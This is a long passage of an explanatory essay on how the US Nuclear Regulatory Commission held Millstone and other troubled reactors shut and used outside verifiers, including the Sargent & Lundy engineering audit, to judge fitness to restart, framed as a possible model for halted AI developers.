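# Independent verification and safety culture in US nuclear restarts, and whether AI developers could prove themselves fit to resume the same way

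## How the NRC holds a reactor shut and decides on its restart

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear power plants in the United States. When a reactor shuts down because a part has failed, the owner normally repairs the part and restarts the reactor. In a few cases the NRC has asked for much more. It lost confidence in the companies running Millstone in Connecticut, where three reactors shut down in 1995 and 1996, and Davis-Besse in Ohio, where one shut down in 2002. It kept the reactors idle until each company could show that its management and working culture had changed as well as its equipment, and outside firms did part of the checking. The two restarts are relevant to whether an artificial intelligence developer, halted because its management had failed, could use outside verifiers to show that it was fit to resume.

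### The agency, the licensee and the power to keep a plant idle

Five commissioners, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, head the NRC. Strictly, "the Commission" means these five people. Everyone else is "the staff", which numbered about 3,000 in 1997 according to *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An executive director for operations leads the staff, and a regional administrator runs each of its four regions. The licensee is the company that holds the licence to operate a reactor. At Millstone, the licensee was Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, part of Northeast Utilities, and at Davis-Besse it was FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company.

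The NRC has no precise definition of a safe plant. It presumes that a plant is safe if the licensee runs it within its approved design and follows the regulations, and it relies on duplicate safety systems in case some fail. Because of this presumption, the agency is slow to order a running reactor to shut down. By 1997 it had done so only once, according to GAO, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987. Usually the licensee shuts the plant down itself, often after heavy involvement by the NRC. The agency has most of its leverage after the shutdown, because it can then refuse to let the plant restart.

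That refusal costs a plant's owner far more than a fine. In the mid-1990s an idle plant cost its owner between $249,000 and $310,000 a day, while the largest fine was $110,000 per violation per day. In fiscal 1996 the NRC fined 28 plants a total of $3.7 million, about what two weeks of idleness cost the owner of one plant.

An order is the strongest of the three instruments that can hold a plant shut. Under NRC rules (10 CFR 2.202), the Commission may issue an order to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. It must state the violations, hazardous conditions or other facts that justify the order, and the licensee must answer in writing. The Commission can also use an order to add conditions to a shutdown that has already begun. At Millstone, two orders in 1996 made outside oversight a condition of restart.

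A confirmatory action letter records what the licensee has agreed to do. The NRC sent one to Davis-Besse on 13 March 2002. As revised that May, it listed six sets of commitments for the company to meet before restart. The first was to quarantine the damaged components, and the second was to find the root cause of the damage. The NRC closed these two items in a letter of 19 September 2003 that gave its reasons, and its staff included that letter in a briefing book assembled shortly before the restart decision (NRC, 2004). A regional administrator normally handles confirmatory action letters. Travers (1999), in *Recommendations Regarding the Senior Management Meeting Process and Ongoing Improvements*, associated them with plants that a region could manage, and orders with plants that needed attention from the executive director and the Commission.

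The third instrument is another NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.54(f), which requires a licensee to answer the NRC's questions in writing, under oath or affirmation. The NRC uses the answers to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence, according to its *Draft Supporting Statement for Collection of Information Under Oath or Affirmation*. The rule by itself requires only information, but at Millstone the NRC attached a deadline. The company had to explain, at least seven days before starting each reactor, what it had done to make sure that it would run the reactor according to its licence, so the reactor stayed off until the company could give that answer.

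### The watch list

During the 1990s the NRC also ranked troubled plants publicly. The practice grew out of a meeting of senior managers that the agency set up in 1986, after Davis-Besse lost the feedwater supply to its steam generators in 1985. The managers met twice a year and kept a "watch list" with three categories. Category 1 plants had improved enough to leave the list. Category 2 plants could operate under close monitoring. Category 3 plants were shut down and needed the Commission's authorization to restart.

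In practice, Category 3 added a formal vote by the Commission, as the transcript of the NRC's *Briefing on Operating Reactors and Fuel Facilities* (1996) shows. At that public meeting, on 25 June 1996, the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, asked why the staff had left Millstone in Category 2 when all three reactors were down and none could restart before the company had answered its 50.54(f) letter. William Russell, who directed the NRC's reactor office, replied that the vote was the distinction, and that the staff had wanted to leave the commissioners some flexibility. Jackson observed that the staff was treating Millstone as a Category 3 plant in everything except the vote. Three days later the NRC's executive director wrote to the company that the Commission had moved all three reactors to Category 3 and would vote on each restart. The technical requirements stayed much the same, but the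 five commissioners would now make the final decision instead of their staff.

A reactor could stay in Category 3 for years. Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama entered it in October 1986 and received permission to restart in November 1995.

The list worked badly as an early warning. Russell told the commissioners that the managers had no numerical or explicit criteria for choosing which plants to discuss. GAO found that the NRC had known that about half the listed plants were poor performers long before it listed them. Cooper, a Nebraska plant that sat idle for nine months in 1994 and 1995 because of long-standing safety failures, never appeared on the list. The staff proposed to abolish the list in 1999.

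### Peach Bottom and the origin of Manual Chapter 0350

The NRC's written procedure for restarts came out of a shutdown in which no equipment had failed. On 10 June 1985 an NRC inspector at Peach Bottom saw an on-duty reactor operator who appeared to be asleep. A year later the agency fined the owner, Philadelphia Electric Company, for a series of operator errors, and its assessors described a complacent attitude toward procedures. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and reading material unrelated to their work. It concluded that every level of plant management knew or should have known, and had done too little or nothing. On 31 March it ordered the company to shut down the one running reactor and keep both reactors shut, because the agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" of safe operation.

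The order required a detailed plan for safe operation before the NRC would consider a restart, and the company's first attempt failed. The plan, submitted in August 1987, named four root causes:

- poor leadership by the plant's managers;
- a late start on training replacement operators;
- a station culture with its roots in fossil-fuel plants and in nuclear practice before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island;
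- slowness at corporate headquarters to see how serious things had become.

According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the staff stopped reviewing an earlier version of the plan in October 1987 for two reasons. The company had not dealt with its past inability to find and correct its own problems, and it had not shown how its proposed actions would address the causes it had named. The revised plan listed nine issues from the shutdown order, linked each to a root cause, and linked each root cause to objectives and specific tasks. The staff accepted it in October 1988.

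All this happened without written criteria. When members of Congress asked what standard would apply, Zech (1988), then the NRC's chairman, answered that in such cases the agency works out the specific corrective actions a plant must complete. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), an audit published that May, found the agency's conduct reasonable. The NRC had approved a corrective action plan, inspected the plant several times, obtained independent reviews and held public meetings. But nothing required it to take these steps, or to repeat them at the next plant. GAO recommended that the NRC adopt criteria covering at least those four elements, and the agency did so on 23 March 1990 in Chapter 0350 of its inspection manual.

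### The steps of the chapter

Manual Chapter 0350 at first applied to restarts after a significant event, a complex hardware problem or a serious management deficiency. By March 2001, a year before the Davis-Besse shutdown, the NRC had tightened the entry conditions. The plant had to be shut down and under a "regulatory hold", such as an order or a confirmatory action letter, and its performance had to fall in one of the two worst columns of the table the NRC uses to sort plants by inspection findings and performance indicators. Managers could still choose whether to use the procedure when a plant met these conditions, but the 2001 version of the chapter, the NRC's *Oversight of Operating Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition with Performance Problems*, directed them to lean toward using it where the licensee was still discovering what had gone wrong.

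The regional administrator then appoints an oversight panel, which replaces routine oversight of the plant. Its members all work for the NRC: typically a regional division director as chair, a headquarters manager as vice-chair, the project manager, the senior inspector stationed at the plant, and a risk analyst.

The panel writes a plan for that plant, listing what the NRC will do before it decides on restart, which issues the licensee must resolve first, and who leads on each. The restart checklist records each issue's root cause, the corrective action and the inspection report that documents the result. New problems can be added during the shutdown. Some concern equipment or violations, and others concern management, such as a failure of management controls to stop earlier safety problems from recurring.

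Many of the tests on such a list call for judgement. *Millstone Restart Review Process* (Taylor, 1997), a paper from the executive director to the commissioners, includes the plan for Millstone Unit 3 as an attachment. To check that the company now corrected its problems properly, inspectors were to sample its internal problem reports and find a "high ratio" of successfully completed ones, but the plan gave no figure. They were also to look for meaningful findings from the company's internal oversight groups and for evidence that managers had acted on them.

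When the licensee has finished the work required before startup, the panel sends a written recommendation, with its reasons, to the regional administrator and the director of the reactor office. The regional administrator normally authorizes the restart after consulting headquarters. If an order is in force, the decision may go to the executive director or the Commission. At Millstone, the decision would have gone to the Commission even without an order, because the plant was on the watch list. The panel remains in place for at least one quarter after restart before it recommends a return to routine oversight. The NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition Due to Significant Performance* (2023), a later edition of the chapter, keeps the panel, the checklist and the authorization by the regional administrator.

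The chapter, as Taylor described it, provided for one kind of independent review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of outside experts who advise the Commission, could examine the restart process and evaluate the actions of both the NRC and the licensee. Neither the 1997 account of the chapter nor the 2001 text includes a requirement for an outside firm to check the licensee. The NRC imposed that requirement at Millstone through separate orders.

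### Safety culture and its neighbours

The Peach Bottom plan used the term "station culture" before it had a settled meaning in the industry. INSAG-4, a 1991 International Atomic Energy Agency document, gave the standard definition of safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants. The definition covers managers and budgets as much as operators.

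A safety-conscious work environment is a narrower idea. It means a workplace where people raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. A common sign that it is missing is a chilling effect, in which workers who have seen a colleague punished for speaking up keep quiet themselves. An employee concerns program is narrower still. It is a channel outside the chain of command for reporting safety problems that a supervisor has ignored or would resent hearing about. A company can set up such a program in weeks, but its workers may still be too frightened to use it.

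A plant can also have a workforce that reports every problem and managers who file the reports and put off the repairs. Such a plant would have a safety-conscious work environment but a poor safety culture. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) drew on interviews with 88 people there and found that many of them, including some at the top of the company, confused the two ideas. The report says that freedom to raise concerns does not by itself assure a good safety culture.

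### Repairing a fault and proving an organization fit

An inspector can test a replaced valve, but judging an organization's fitness to resume requires predicting how people will behave once production is earning money again and fewer inspectors are watching. Fitness to resume here means evidence that a halted organization can now run its activity safely. When the NRC staff accepted Philadelphia Electric's plan, it judged only that the company had identified the right causes and proposed adequate measures. The staff would use inspections and the plant's performance over time to determine whether those measures were working.

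Cooper shows what can happen without that second step. The NRC let the plant restart after its shutdown in the mid-1990s, and inspectors told GAO that the agency had based its decision on the company's plans and promises and on the company's monitoring of its own progress. Performance improved for several months and then declined quickly. An NRC audit later found that many of the problems managers had promised to fix remained.

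The NRC was also poorly equipped to judge management directly. It had dropped a management assessment from its inspection guidance in the early 1990s, and it deliberately kept comments on managers' competence out of its inspection reports. NRC officials told GAO that competence was the licensee's responsibility and that the agency lacked the skills and experience to assess it. When GAO published those answers in May 1997, the NRC was holding three reactors shut at Millstone. Taylor had told the commissioners that the staff was applying Manual Chapter 0350 there because it was concerned about how effective the company's management was.

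## Why Millstone was held shut and two outside verifiers were ordered, 1995–1996

The NRC's doubts about Millstone's management grew out of a dispute over used fuel. To refuel a reactor, operators move fuel from the core into a pool of water, where cooling systems carry off its heat. Each plant's licence rests on the design described in its safety analysis report. Under Millstone Unit 1's report, crews would normally remove only part of the core, after waiting for the fuel to lose some of its heat. In practice they emptied the whole core, and sometimes started long before the wait was over.

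George Galatis, an engineer at the company, came across the problem in March 1992 while ordering a part for the pool's cooling system. According to *Nuclear Warriors*, a March 1996 article in Time, he looked for the heat-load calculation in the safety report and found none. The plant was putting 23 million British thermal units of heat into a pool that the company had analysed for 8 million. Galatis feared that the pool could boil if the main cooling system failed while the pool held the full core. He wrote a memo in June 1992, and the company did nothing with it for three months.

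The company later hired consultants, who eventually agreed with Galatis. It then brought in Jim Partlow, a retired NRC official, who spent part of a four-hour interview questioning Galatis about his motives. After reading the technical reports, Partlow told the company in March 1994 that it had taken too long to respond and ought to reward Galatis, Time reported. Eric DeBarba, a company vice-president, told the magazine that the calculations were too cautious, since the pool had never boiled and staff would have had plenty of time to correct a problem.

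DeBarba may have been right about the margin. The company asked for a licence amendment in July 1995, and in November the NRC granted one allowing full-core unloading under restrictions. In a letter to a Connecticut resident, the NRC (1996) explained that its staff had judged that these restrictions gave adequate protection. The review took less than four months. The practice had gone on without approval for about 20 years, including three years after the company's own engineer had objected.

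On 21 August 1995 Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the NRC to suspend the licence, and newspapers across New England took up the story. According to Time, Galatis then found in the operators' logs that crews had moved fuel as early as 65 hours after shutdown, a quarter of the required wait. Years later, *Millstone ghosts emerge with new problems*, a piece by the editorial page editor of the local newspaper, The Day, said that the NRC cracked down hard only after pressure from the press and politicians had grown. The editor had reported many of the original stories, so he was not a neutral witness, but the dates fit his account.

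### Three shutdowns in five months

The company shut Unit 1 on 4 November 1995 for a planned 50-day refuelling. On 5 December the NRC's acting Inspector General, whose office investigates the agency, presented his findings on the case at a public meeting in New London. Eight days later the NRC sent the company its 50.54(f) letter for Unit 1, and the outage became open-ended.

Unit 2 followed on 20 February 1996. The company found that debris could clog valves in both trains of the system that injects water into the reactor after a loss of coolant. Two days later it issued Adverse Condition Report 7007 (ACR 7007), an internal investigation of why Unit 1's safety analysis report contained so many errors. Jackson (1996), writing to Connecticut's members of Congress that August, enclosed an NRC order that lists the five causes the company had found:

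- errors and omissions in the original safety analysis report of 1986–87;
- administrative programs that did not fully cover the NRC's requirements;
- failure to carry out even those programs in full;
- a pattern of managers leaving known weaknesses uncorrected;
- failure of the company's oversight groups to alert management to that pattern, or to the fact that its corrections were not working.

Together these amount to a breakdown in configuration control, which means keeping a plant's design documents, equipment and operating procedures consistent with each other. The company acknowledged that the same causes could have produced the same errors at Units 2 and 3 and at its sister plant, Connecticut Yankee.

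Unit 3 was then running at full power, and NRC inspections there had not found design faults on the scale of those at the other two units. On 7 March the agency asked how the company would deal with the implications of ACR 7007 for Unit 3. It then carried out a special inspection, which found similar deficiencies. The company shut the reactor down on 30 March because isolation valves serving a backup feedwater pump did not meet NRC requirements. It soon discovered that its stress calculations for the pipes of a containment spray system had not properly accounted for the design temperatures. Both faults had existed since the reactor began operating more than ten years earlier.

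Some of the errors at the site were simple. At Unit 2, someone had extended a drain line to just outside a building without documenting the change. The line froze and disabled both trains of the service water system. At Units 2 and 3, workers had installed transmitters without removing the plastic shipping plugs.

The company's count of deficiencies also kept rising. On 20 June 1996 it reported 881, of which it planned to correct 378 before restarting Unit 3. On 2 July it reported 1,187 and planned to correct 597 before the restart. The NRC could not tell from these figures how many deficiencies the company had yet to find, though an honest search may well produce a rising count at first.

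### What the company had known since 1991

In December 1995 the NRC's executive director set up the Millstone Independent Review Group to examine how the company and the NRC had each handled workers' safety concerns. The group studied selected cases from 1985 to 1995 and interviewed more than 40 people, according to Thompson (1997), in *Followup to the Annual Report on Allegations and Responses to Recommendations*. Its report of September 1996 described an unhealthy work environment that had not tolerated dissent for at least several years. The NRC published a summary with a press release, *NRC Issues Report on Millstone Allegations; Requires Third-Party Oversight of Employee Concerns* (1996), which gives seven root causes:

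- ineffective problem resolution and performance measures;
- insensitivity to employees' needs;
- reluctance to admit mistakes;
- an inappropriate management style and poor support for employees with concerns;
- poor communication and teamwork;
- lack of accountability;
- poor implementation of the company's Nuclear Safety Concerns Program, its channel for such reports.

The group saw one failure behind all seven: top managers had not given the visible leadership needed to change attitudes.

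Some of the group's evidence was weaker than it looks. Millstone workers had brought the NRC an average of 42 allegations a year, from which the group inferred that the company's own channels for raising concerns did not work. Thompson reported that the average reactor site produced 10 in fiscal 1996, but he warned that such counts also depend on the size of the workforce and its relations with management. Watts Bar in Tennessee averaged 56 a year over five years, and it was finishing construction for much of that time. The group also found that the vast majority of the Millstone concerns had little safety significance. The evidence of retaliation was stronger, because the NRC had fined the company three times since 1993 for discriminating against employees who raised concerns, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997).

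The company's own teams had been reaching similar conclusions for five years. In August 1991 a task group reported a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers. Two more groups found weaknesses in configuration management that September and October. In May 1995 an outside evaluator hired by the company found that the company had not fully moved from its 1980s culture to one that encouraged people to report problems.

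Two more reports followed in 1996. In January a company team criticized an "arrogant" management style that had eroded employees' trust and found that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns, according to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (1996). In July the company's Fundamental Cause Assessment Team concluded that top management had not led effectively, that the nuclear organization had not kept high standards, and that its leaders were weak in management and interpersonal skills.

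These reports were not fully independent of one another, since the later teams knew of the earlier findings. "None of the findings of this team are new," the review group wrote, according to the NRC's summary. The repetition still showed the NRC that the company could identify its own problems, sometimes bluntly, but had not acted on them. Another plan from the company was therefore weak evidence that anything would change.

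In the August order, Russell, the reactor office's director, concluded that the company's programs were not sufficient by themselves because the company had a history of leaving corrective actions incomplete. At an enforcement conference that December, the company admitted all the violations under discussion and acknowledged that it had concentrated on justifying deficiencies when it should have corrected them. A year later the NRC proposed a fine of $2.1 million, and the largest part, $1 million, was for failures of corrective action.

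### The NRC's own failures

The NRC had also missed or mishandled much of this. Its regional staff knew that Unit 1's crews unloaded the full core but told the Inspector General they had not known that this conflicted with the safety analysis report. In a letter from Jackson to Senator Joseph Lieberman, the NRC (1995) acknowledged that headquarters staff had missed opportunities to evaluate the practice. The Inspector General found no evidence that NRC staff had conspired with the company to hide it.

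Gejdenson (1996), a Connecticut congressman, drew a plainer explanation from the Inspector General's report. The inspectors stationed at Millstone had received no plant-specific briefing, and they often assumed that its licence allowed full-core unloading because they had seen it done elsewhere. "The agency completely failed," the acting Inspector General told Time. By the NRC's account, its later survey of other plants found that nine sites with fifteen reactors also had to change their licensing documents or practices. The fuel pool alone therefore cannot explain why the NRC imposed two special orders on Millstone.

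The NRC treated people who raised concerns no better. *Concerns with NRC Handling of Allegations at Millstone* (Martin, 1991), a memo to the Inspector General, passed on a complaint that radiation alarm horns had been inappropriately silenced. The person who complained had first reported this in 1988 and several times since, and objected that the NRC had still taken no enforcement action. In Galatis's case, according to *Time*, an NRC investigator discussed his charges with the company, a breach of confidentiality that the agency called "inadvertent".

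The review group found six weak areas in the NRC's handling of Millstone allegations, including poor follow-up of discrimination and unclear enforcement. It traced them partly to NRC staff seeing allegations as a burden that took time from more important work. It also thought the staff had underestimated the chilling effect.

The group made eight recommendations, and the staff disputed some of them in January 1997. Thompson, then acting executive director, pointed out that the cases predated the reforms that followed a 1994 review. He accepted that inspectors should stop recording "no apparent chilling effect" at plants with discrimination claims pending. The group also wanted the NRC to develop better ways of measuring whether employees trusted management, because it had found that employees did not give meaningful answers to direct questions. The staff replied that it did not believe anyone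 could quantify such trust. By then the NRC had ordered an outside firm to survey Millstone's employees.

### The terms of the two orders

The confirmatory order of 14 August 1996 created the Independent Corrective Action Verification Program (ICAVP), the outside engineering audit. Confirmatory orders turn a licensee's promises into legal requirements. The company met the NRC staff on 12 August, sent its commitments the next day and waived its right to a hearing. Its consent was partly a formality, since Jackson had already announced on a visit to Millstone that the Commission would require the audit.

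Under the order, a team of engineers would examine selected systems at each reactor in depth, covering every modification since the reactor received its licence. The team would check the equipment and procedures against the design and licensing bases, and check each system's performance by reviewing test records or observing tests. It would also review the company's corrections.

Two provisions made this a test of the company as well as of its equipment. The team could start only after the company had finished its own search for problems, so any fault the team found would be one the company had missed. The team also had to choose which systems to examine by their importance to safety, and show that the results were representative of the systems it did not examine.

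The NRC issued the order of 24 October without the company's prior consent. The company had 60 days to submit and begin carrying out a plan to resolve employees' safety concerns and protect those who raised them. An outside organization with free access to the site would oversee the plan, audit the company's handling of concerns, investigate alleged harassment where necessary, and survey employees.

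The order also set out what this organization should do when a worker brought it a safety concern. It would first encourage the worker to tell the company, and then to tell the NRC. If the worker refused both, the organization itself had to pass the concern to the NRC. It had to keep the worker's identity from others but could not withhold it from the NRC.

| Term | Engineering audit, 14 August | Employee concerns, 24 October |
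|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier | The company, subject to NRC approval | The company, which must propose an organization within 30 days |
| Who pays | The company, which must contract for the work | The company, which must retain the organization |
| What the NRC approves | The team's members and its audit plan | The organization and its oversight plan, on which the public may comment |
| What independence means | Separate from the company and its design contractors; the NRC also considers past design reviews for the company and financial interests in Northeast Utilities | No member has had direct previous involvement in the Millstone activities under oversight |
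| Who receives findings | The company and the NRC at the same time, as work proceeds | The company and the NRC at the same time, at least quarterly |
| When the duty ends | When the team completes the audit to the NRC's satisfaction, which must happen before that reactor restarts | When the company's performance satisfies the NRC that it has corrected the underlying conditions |

Neither order has a separate clause on fees, but the company had to hire the verifier and therefore pay it. A firm that depends on its client for payment has a reason to soften bad news, and sending reports to the NRC and the company at the same time was one safeguard against that. Managers at Millstone had been able to leave critical internal reports unanswered since 1991. Under the orders, the NRC would see each finding as soon as they did, and the company had to answer it in writing. In the engineering audit,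 the company also had to give reasons wherever it disagreed, and the audit team would give the NRC its opinion of the company's proposed solutions.

The NRC also planned to oversee the engineers and carry out its own inspections, using a headquarters team led by a senior executive, according to the press release *NRC Issues Order Requiring Independent Assessment of Millstone Corrective Actions* (1996). The five commissioners, rather than either verifier, would decide whether to authorize a restart.

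The October order's definition of independence excluded people who had worked on the activities under review but did not mention financial interests. The NRC evidently noticed the omission. Callan (1998) told the commissioners in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* that the agency had approved Little Harbor Consultants for the role in April 1997, subject to confirmation of the firm's financial independence.

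The engineers could finish their audit before a restart, but oversight of employee concerns could continue once a reactor was running, because managers' behaviour might change after the restart. In its covering letter, the NRC said it expected to reconsider the need for this oversight 12 to 24 months after the company had put its plan into effect.

Local officials still had doubts about letting the company choose. In October 1996 the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1997), created by Connecticut's legislature, wrote to Jackson with concerns about how the company had selected its engineering contractor and which systems the contractor would examine. When she was slow to reply, the council appointed five people, including members of the public, to look into the contractor's independence. It also concluded that the NRC, which would now approve both verifiers, shared responsibility with the company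 for letting conditions at Millstone continue for years.

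## The outside audit of Millstone's engineering, 1997–1999

In August 1996 the NRC ordered an engineering audit, the Independent Corrective Action Verification Program (ICAVP), which had three layers. Northeast Nuclear Energy Company first reviewed the design of its own reactor. An outside engineering firm then audited that review, and NRC inspectors examined the work of both. Unit 3 was the first reactor to go through the whole process, with Sargent & Lundy as the outside firm.

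The company's own review was by far the largest layer. It covered all 88 systems that the company had classed as safety-related or important to accident risk. The company estimated that the review took about 700,000 person-hours, according to *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a paper in which the NRC's executive director presented the staff's case for restart to the commissioners. The review led to 223 modifications, 195 procedure changes and 491 changes to the safety analysis report. Sargent & Lundy spent about 160,000 hours on its audit, and the NRC about 12,000 hours on inspections.

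The outside engineers could not repeat the whole review, so they tested a sample of it. If they found little that the company had missed in the systems they examined, the NRC could put some trust in the company's work on the others. If they found a lot, the company would have to search again.

The company was supposed to finish its search for problems before the audit began, but the two overlapped by about seven weeks. Sargent & Lundy started the audit on 27 May 1997, when the company had finished searching half of the systems, and the company declared its search complete on 17 July.

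### The three tiers

The NRC staff divided the audit into three tiers. In Tier 1, Sargent & Lundy examined 15 of the 88 systems in depth. Its engineers reviewed each system's original design and later modifications. They checked whether the system could deliver the required flow, whether it would work after any single failure, and whether its pipes and supports could withstand an earthquake. They walked through the plant to compare the equipment with the drawings, and they read the procedures and training material for each system. The 15 systems connected to 51 others, which the engineers examined only as far as the connections required.

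Tier 2 started from the accidents analyzed in the safety analysis report, such as a burst coolant pipe. Each analysis assumes that certain equipment will work as required, for example that a pump will start, a valve will open, or water will arrive at a certain rate. The NRC called these assumptions critical design characteristics. For 22 systems that limit the consequences of accidents, Sargent & Lundy checked the characteristics against test records or design calculations. This review was much lighter than Tier 1's. Five of the 22 systems were also in Tier 1, so the two tiers together covered little more than a third of the 88 systems.

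In Tier 3 the engineers looked at how the company made changes. A plant can drift from its documented design without a formal modification, for example when someone adjusts an alarm setting, revises a drawing or substitutes a spare part. Sargent & Lundy reviewed 11 processes for making such changes and about 300 past changes, mostly from systems outside Tier 1 and sampled from each five-year period since the plant received its licence. It also judged whether the company's current procedures would keep the design records accurate. Of the three tiers, this one came closest to testing the organization as well as the equipment.

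Sargent & Lundy also reviewed the company's corrections. For each one, it checked whether the company had found the root cause, looked for the same fault elsewhere, fixed the problem adequately and correctly scheduled the work for before or after restart. In all, its engineers examined about 1,500 calculations, 2,600 drawings, 690 procedures and 2,520 components. About 100 people served as technical reviewers.

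### An auditor chosen and paid by the company

The company proposed Sargent & Lundy in December 1996, and members of the public objected. Their main complaint, as Taylor, then the NRC's executive director, summarized it, was that the contractor earned a substantial part of its income from the commercial nuclear industry, and that the company had selected it and would pay it. Besides wanting to please its client, such a firm might fear that other reactor owners would come to see it as difficult.

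The NRC staff agreed that beyond some level of technical or financial ties, nobody could be sure of a contractor's independence. But they also wanted people who knew how to audit a reactor, and Taylor said it was hard in practice to find a competent firm that had never been involved with the licensee. The NRC therefore accepted an industry contractor paid by the licensee and added safeguards.

The NRC checked that Sargent & Lundy, its subsidiaries and its retirement and savings plans did not directly own stock or bonds in Northeast Utilities. Each specialist signed a conflict-of-interest statement, and NRC staff interviewed all of them, including those who joined later, to confirm that none had worked on Unit 3 or had a financial interest in its owners or designers. The firm had once done work related to Unit 3, on how equipment not built to withstand earthquakes might affect safety systems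 during one. The NRC noted this as an exception and approved the firm anyway. Northeast Utilities told the NRC that Sargent & Lundy would do no other work at any of its plants during the contract and would not seek any for 12 months afterwards.

To limit contact, Sargent & Lundy did most of its work away from Millstone and had to communicate with the company mostly in writing. NRC staff monitored every conversation between them that was not purely administrative, and the NRC kept a coordinator at the site full time. The firm sent each discrepancy report to the NRC and the company at the same time, as the order required. It also sent a copy to Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council and posted the report on a public website two business days later. The company's replies went online too. Observers from the council joined many of the calls and meetings.

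All this slowed the audit. Callan acknowledged that the rules on contact made exchanging technical information time-consuming and inefficient. Sargent & Lundy often had to write again because the company had not understood its request or had given an unclear answer.

These measures dealt better with the firm's dependence on Northeast Utilities than with its dependence on the industry. The ban on further work covered only that utility, so Sargent & Lundy could still seek contracts from every other reactor owner in the country, and those owners could read its findings online, as the public could. The NRC guarded against that kind of bias mainly by inspecting some of the same systems itself.

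The company could also have undermined the audit by preparing the systems it expected the engineers to examine. To prevent this, the NRC chose some of the systems itself and left the rest to a public draw. On 3 June 1997 it named the first four, after considering each system's importance to risk, complexity, number of past modifications and record of problems. These were service water and three systems that work together to remove heat from the containment building after an accident. The NRC then gave the state council a list of 24 other systems in nine groups, which a council subcommittee reviewed and approved. On the evening of 17 July, the day the company declared its search complete, members of the public at a council meeting drew two groups at random: the emergency diesel generators and a set of ventilation systems. Together these groups supplied 11 of the 15 systems.

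### What Sargent & Lundy found

Any Sargent & Lundy reviewer could open a discrepancy report. If the firm considered the report valid, the company had to answer it, and the firm then decided whether the answer was good enough. Disputes the two could not settle went to the NRC. The NRC sorted the findings into four levels of significance, and in January 1998 it told the company how it would probably respond to each.

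| Level | Meaning | Unit 3 findings, 21 May 1998 | Likely NRC response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system did not meet its design or licensing bases and could not do its job | 0 | Add one or more systems to the audit |
| 2 | One of a system's duplicate trains did not meet those bases and could not do its job | 0 | Look for similar faults in other systems |
| 3 | A system did not meet those bases but could still do its job | 18 | Possibly look for similar faults elsewhere, if the company's corrections were ineffective |
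| 4 | A minor error in a system that met those bases | 580 | Widen the audit only if an uncorrected trend cast doubt on the plant's design or licensing bases |

By 21 May 1998 Sargent & Lundy had issued 1,100 reports. It judged 126 of them invalid before the company had to reply. After reading the company's replies, it agreed that 241 reports showed no discrepancy and that the company had already found the problems in another 98. The firm and the company agreed on 598 new findings, which are the ones in the table. A few dozen reports were still open.

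One Level 3 finding concerned a calculation about fan blades breaking loose and becoming missiles. Another was a temporary repair that departed from the engineering code without the NRC's permission. The audit ended with 22 Level 3 findings, according to *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2* (Travers, 1999). The company had to restore compliance with the design and licensing bases in every case before restart.

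The number of Level 4 findings, 580, worried some observers. The staff explained that Sargent & Lundy had checked calculations line by line, while the company had checked only their inputs, assumptions and methods and whether the results were reasonable. About 40 per cent of the findings were calculation errors that did not change the conclusions. The company could correct them after restart, by the end of the next refuelling outage.

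That was a reasonable judgement about the equipment, but the findings were less reassuring about the company's engineers. Sargent & Lundy and the NRC both found a pattern of carelessness in doing and checking calculations, and six of the 18 Level 3 findings were in calculations. The firm also found so many errors and omissions in two of the company's equipment databases that it considered the data suspect for use in design. It recommended improvements but did not make them a condition of restart. Overall, its interim report of 8 May 1998 concluded that the company's review had been effective and that the 15 systems met their design and licensing bases.

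The NRC's standard for a bad result shifted during the audit. In January 1997, Taylor defined a "defect" as any condition that put the plant outside its licensing bases, and warned that defects could lead the NRC to suspend, widen or repeat the audit. Confirmed Level 3 findings met that definition. The staff introduced the four levels in July 1997, after the audit had begun. It sent its list of likely responses six months later, after the agency's Inspector General, the state council and members of the public had raised concerns.

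Members of the public had asked for fixed triggers that would widen the audit automatically. The NRC staff refused, saying that detailed design reviews were too complex for such triggers. The objection had some merit, since a single mismatch between a drawing and a valve would hardly justify starting over. But the NRC decided how to respond to the findings after seeing eight months of them, which weakened the audit as a test that the company could fail. The staff never formally widened the audit.

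### What 15 systems can show about 88

The staff had considered a statistical approach to choosing the number of systems. If a fraction *p* of the systems are defective and an auditor picks *n* at random, the chance of finding no defective system is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have 95 per cent assurance that at least 95 per cent of the systems are sound, the auditor needs a sample large enough that, if 5 per cent were defective, the chance of finding none would be below 5 per cent. That chance is 0.95^58, or 0.051, with 58 systems and 0.0485 with 59, so the staff arrived at a minimum of 59.

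Taylor rejected the method for two reasons. An in-depth audit of 59 systems would take an extraordinary amount of work, which he thought unjustified. The formula also treats the systems as essentially identical, but they ranged from the starter of a diesel generator to the plant's vital 4,160-volt power supply. He pointed out that earlier outside reviews at plants about to receive their licences had typically covered one to three systems, and that the NRC's own design inspections usually covered one. The 1997 plan called for four systems, which counted as 15 on the company's list because the staff defined a system more broadly than the company did.

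Setting (1 − *p*)^15 equal to 0.05 in the same formula gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 0.18. An auditor who found no defective system in a sample of 15 could therefore be 95 per cent confident only that at most about 18 per cent of all the systems were defective, or about 16 systems at Unit 3. With a sample of four, the upper limit would be 53 per cent.

Even the figure of 18 per cent depends on assumptions that the audit did not meet:

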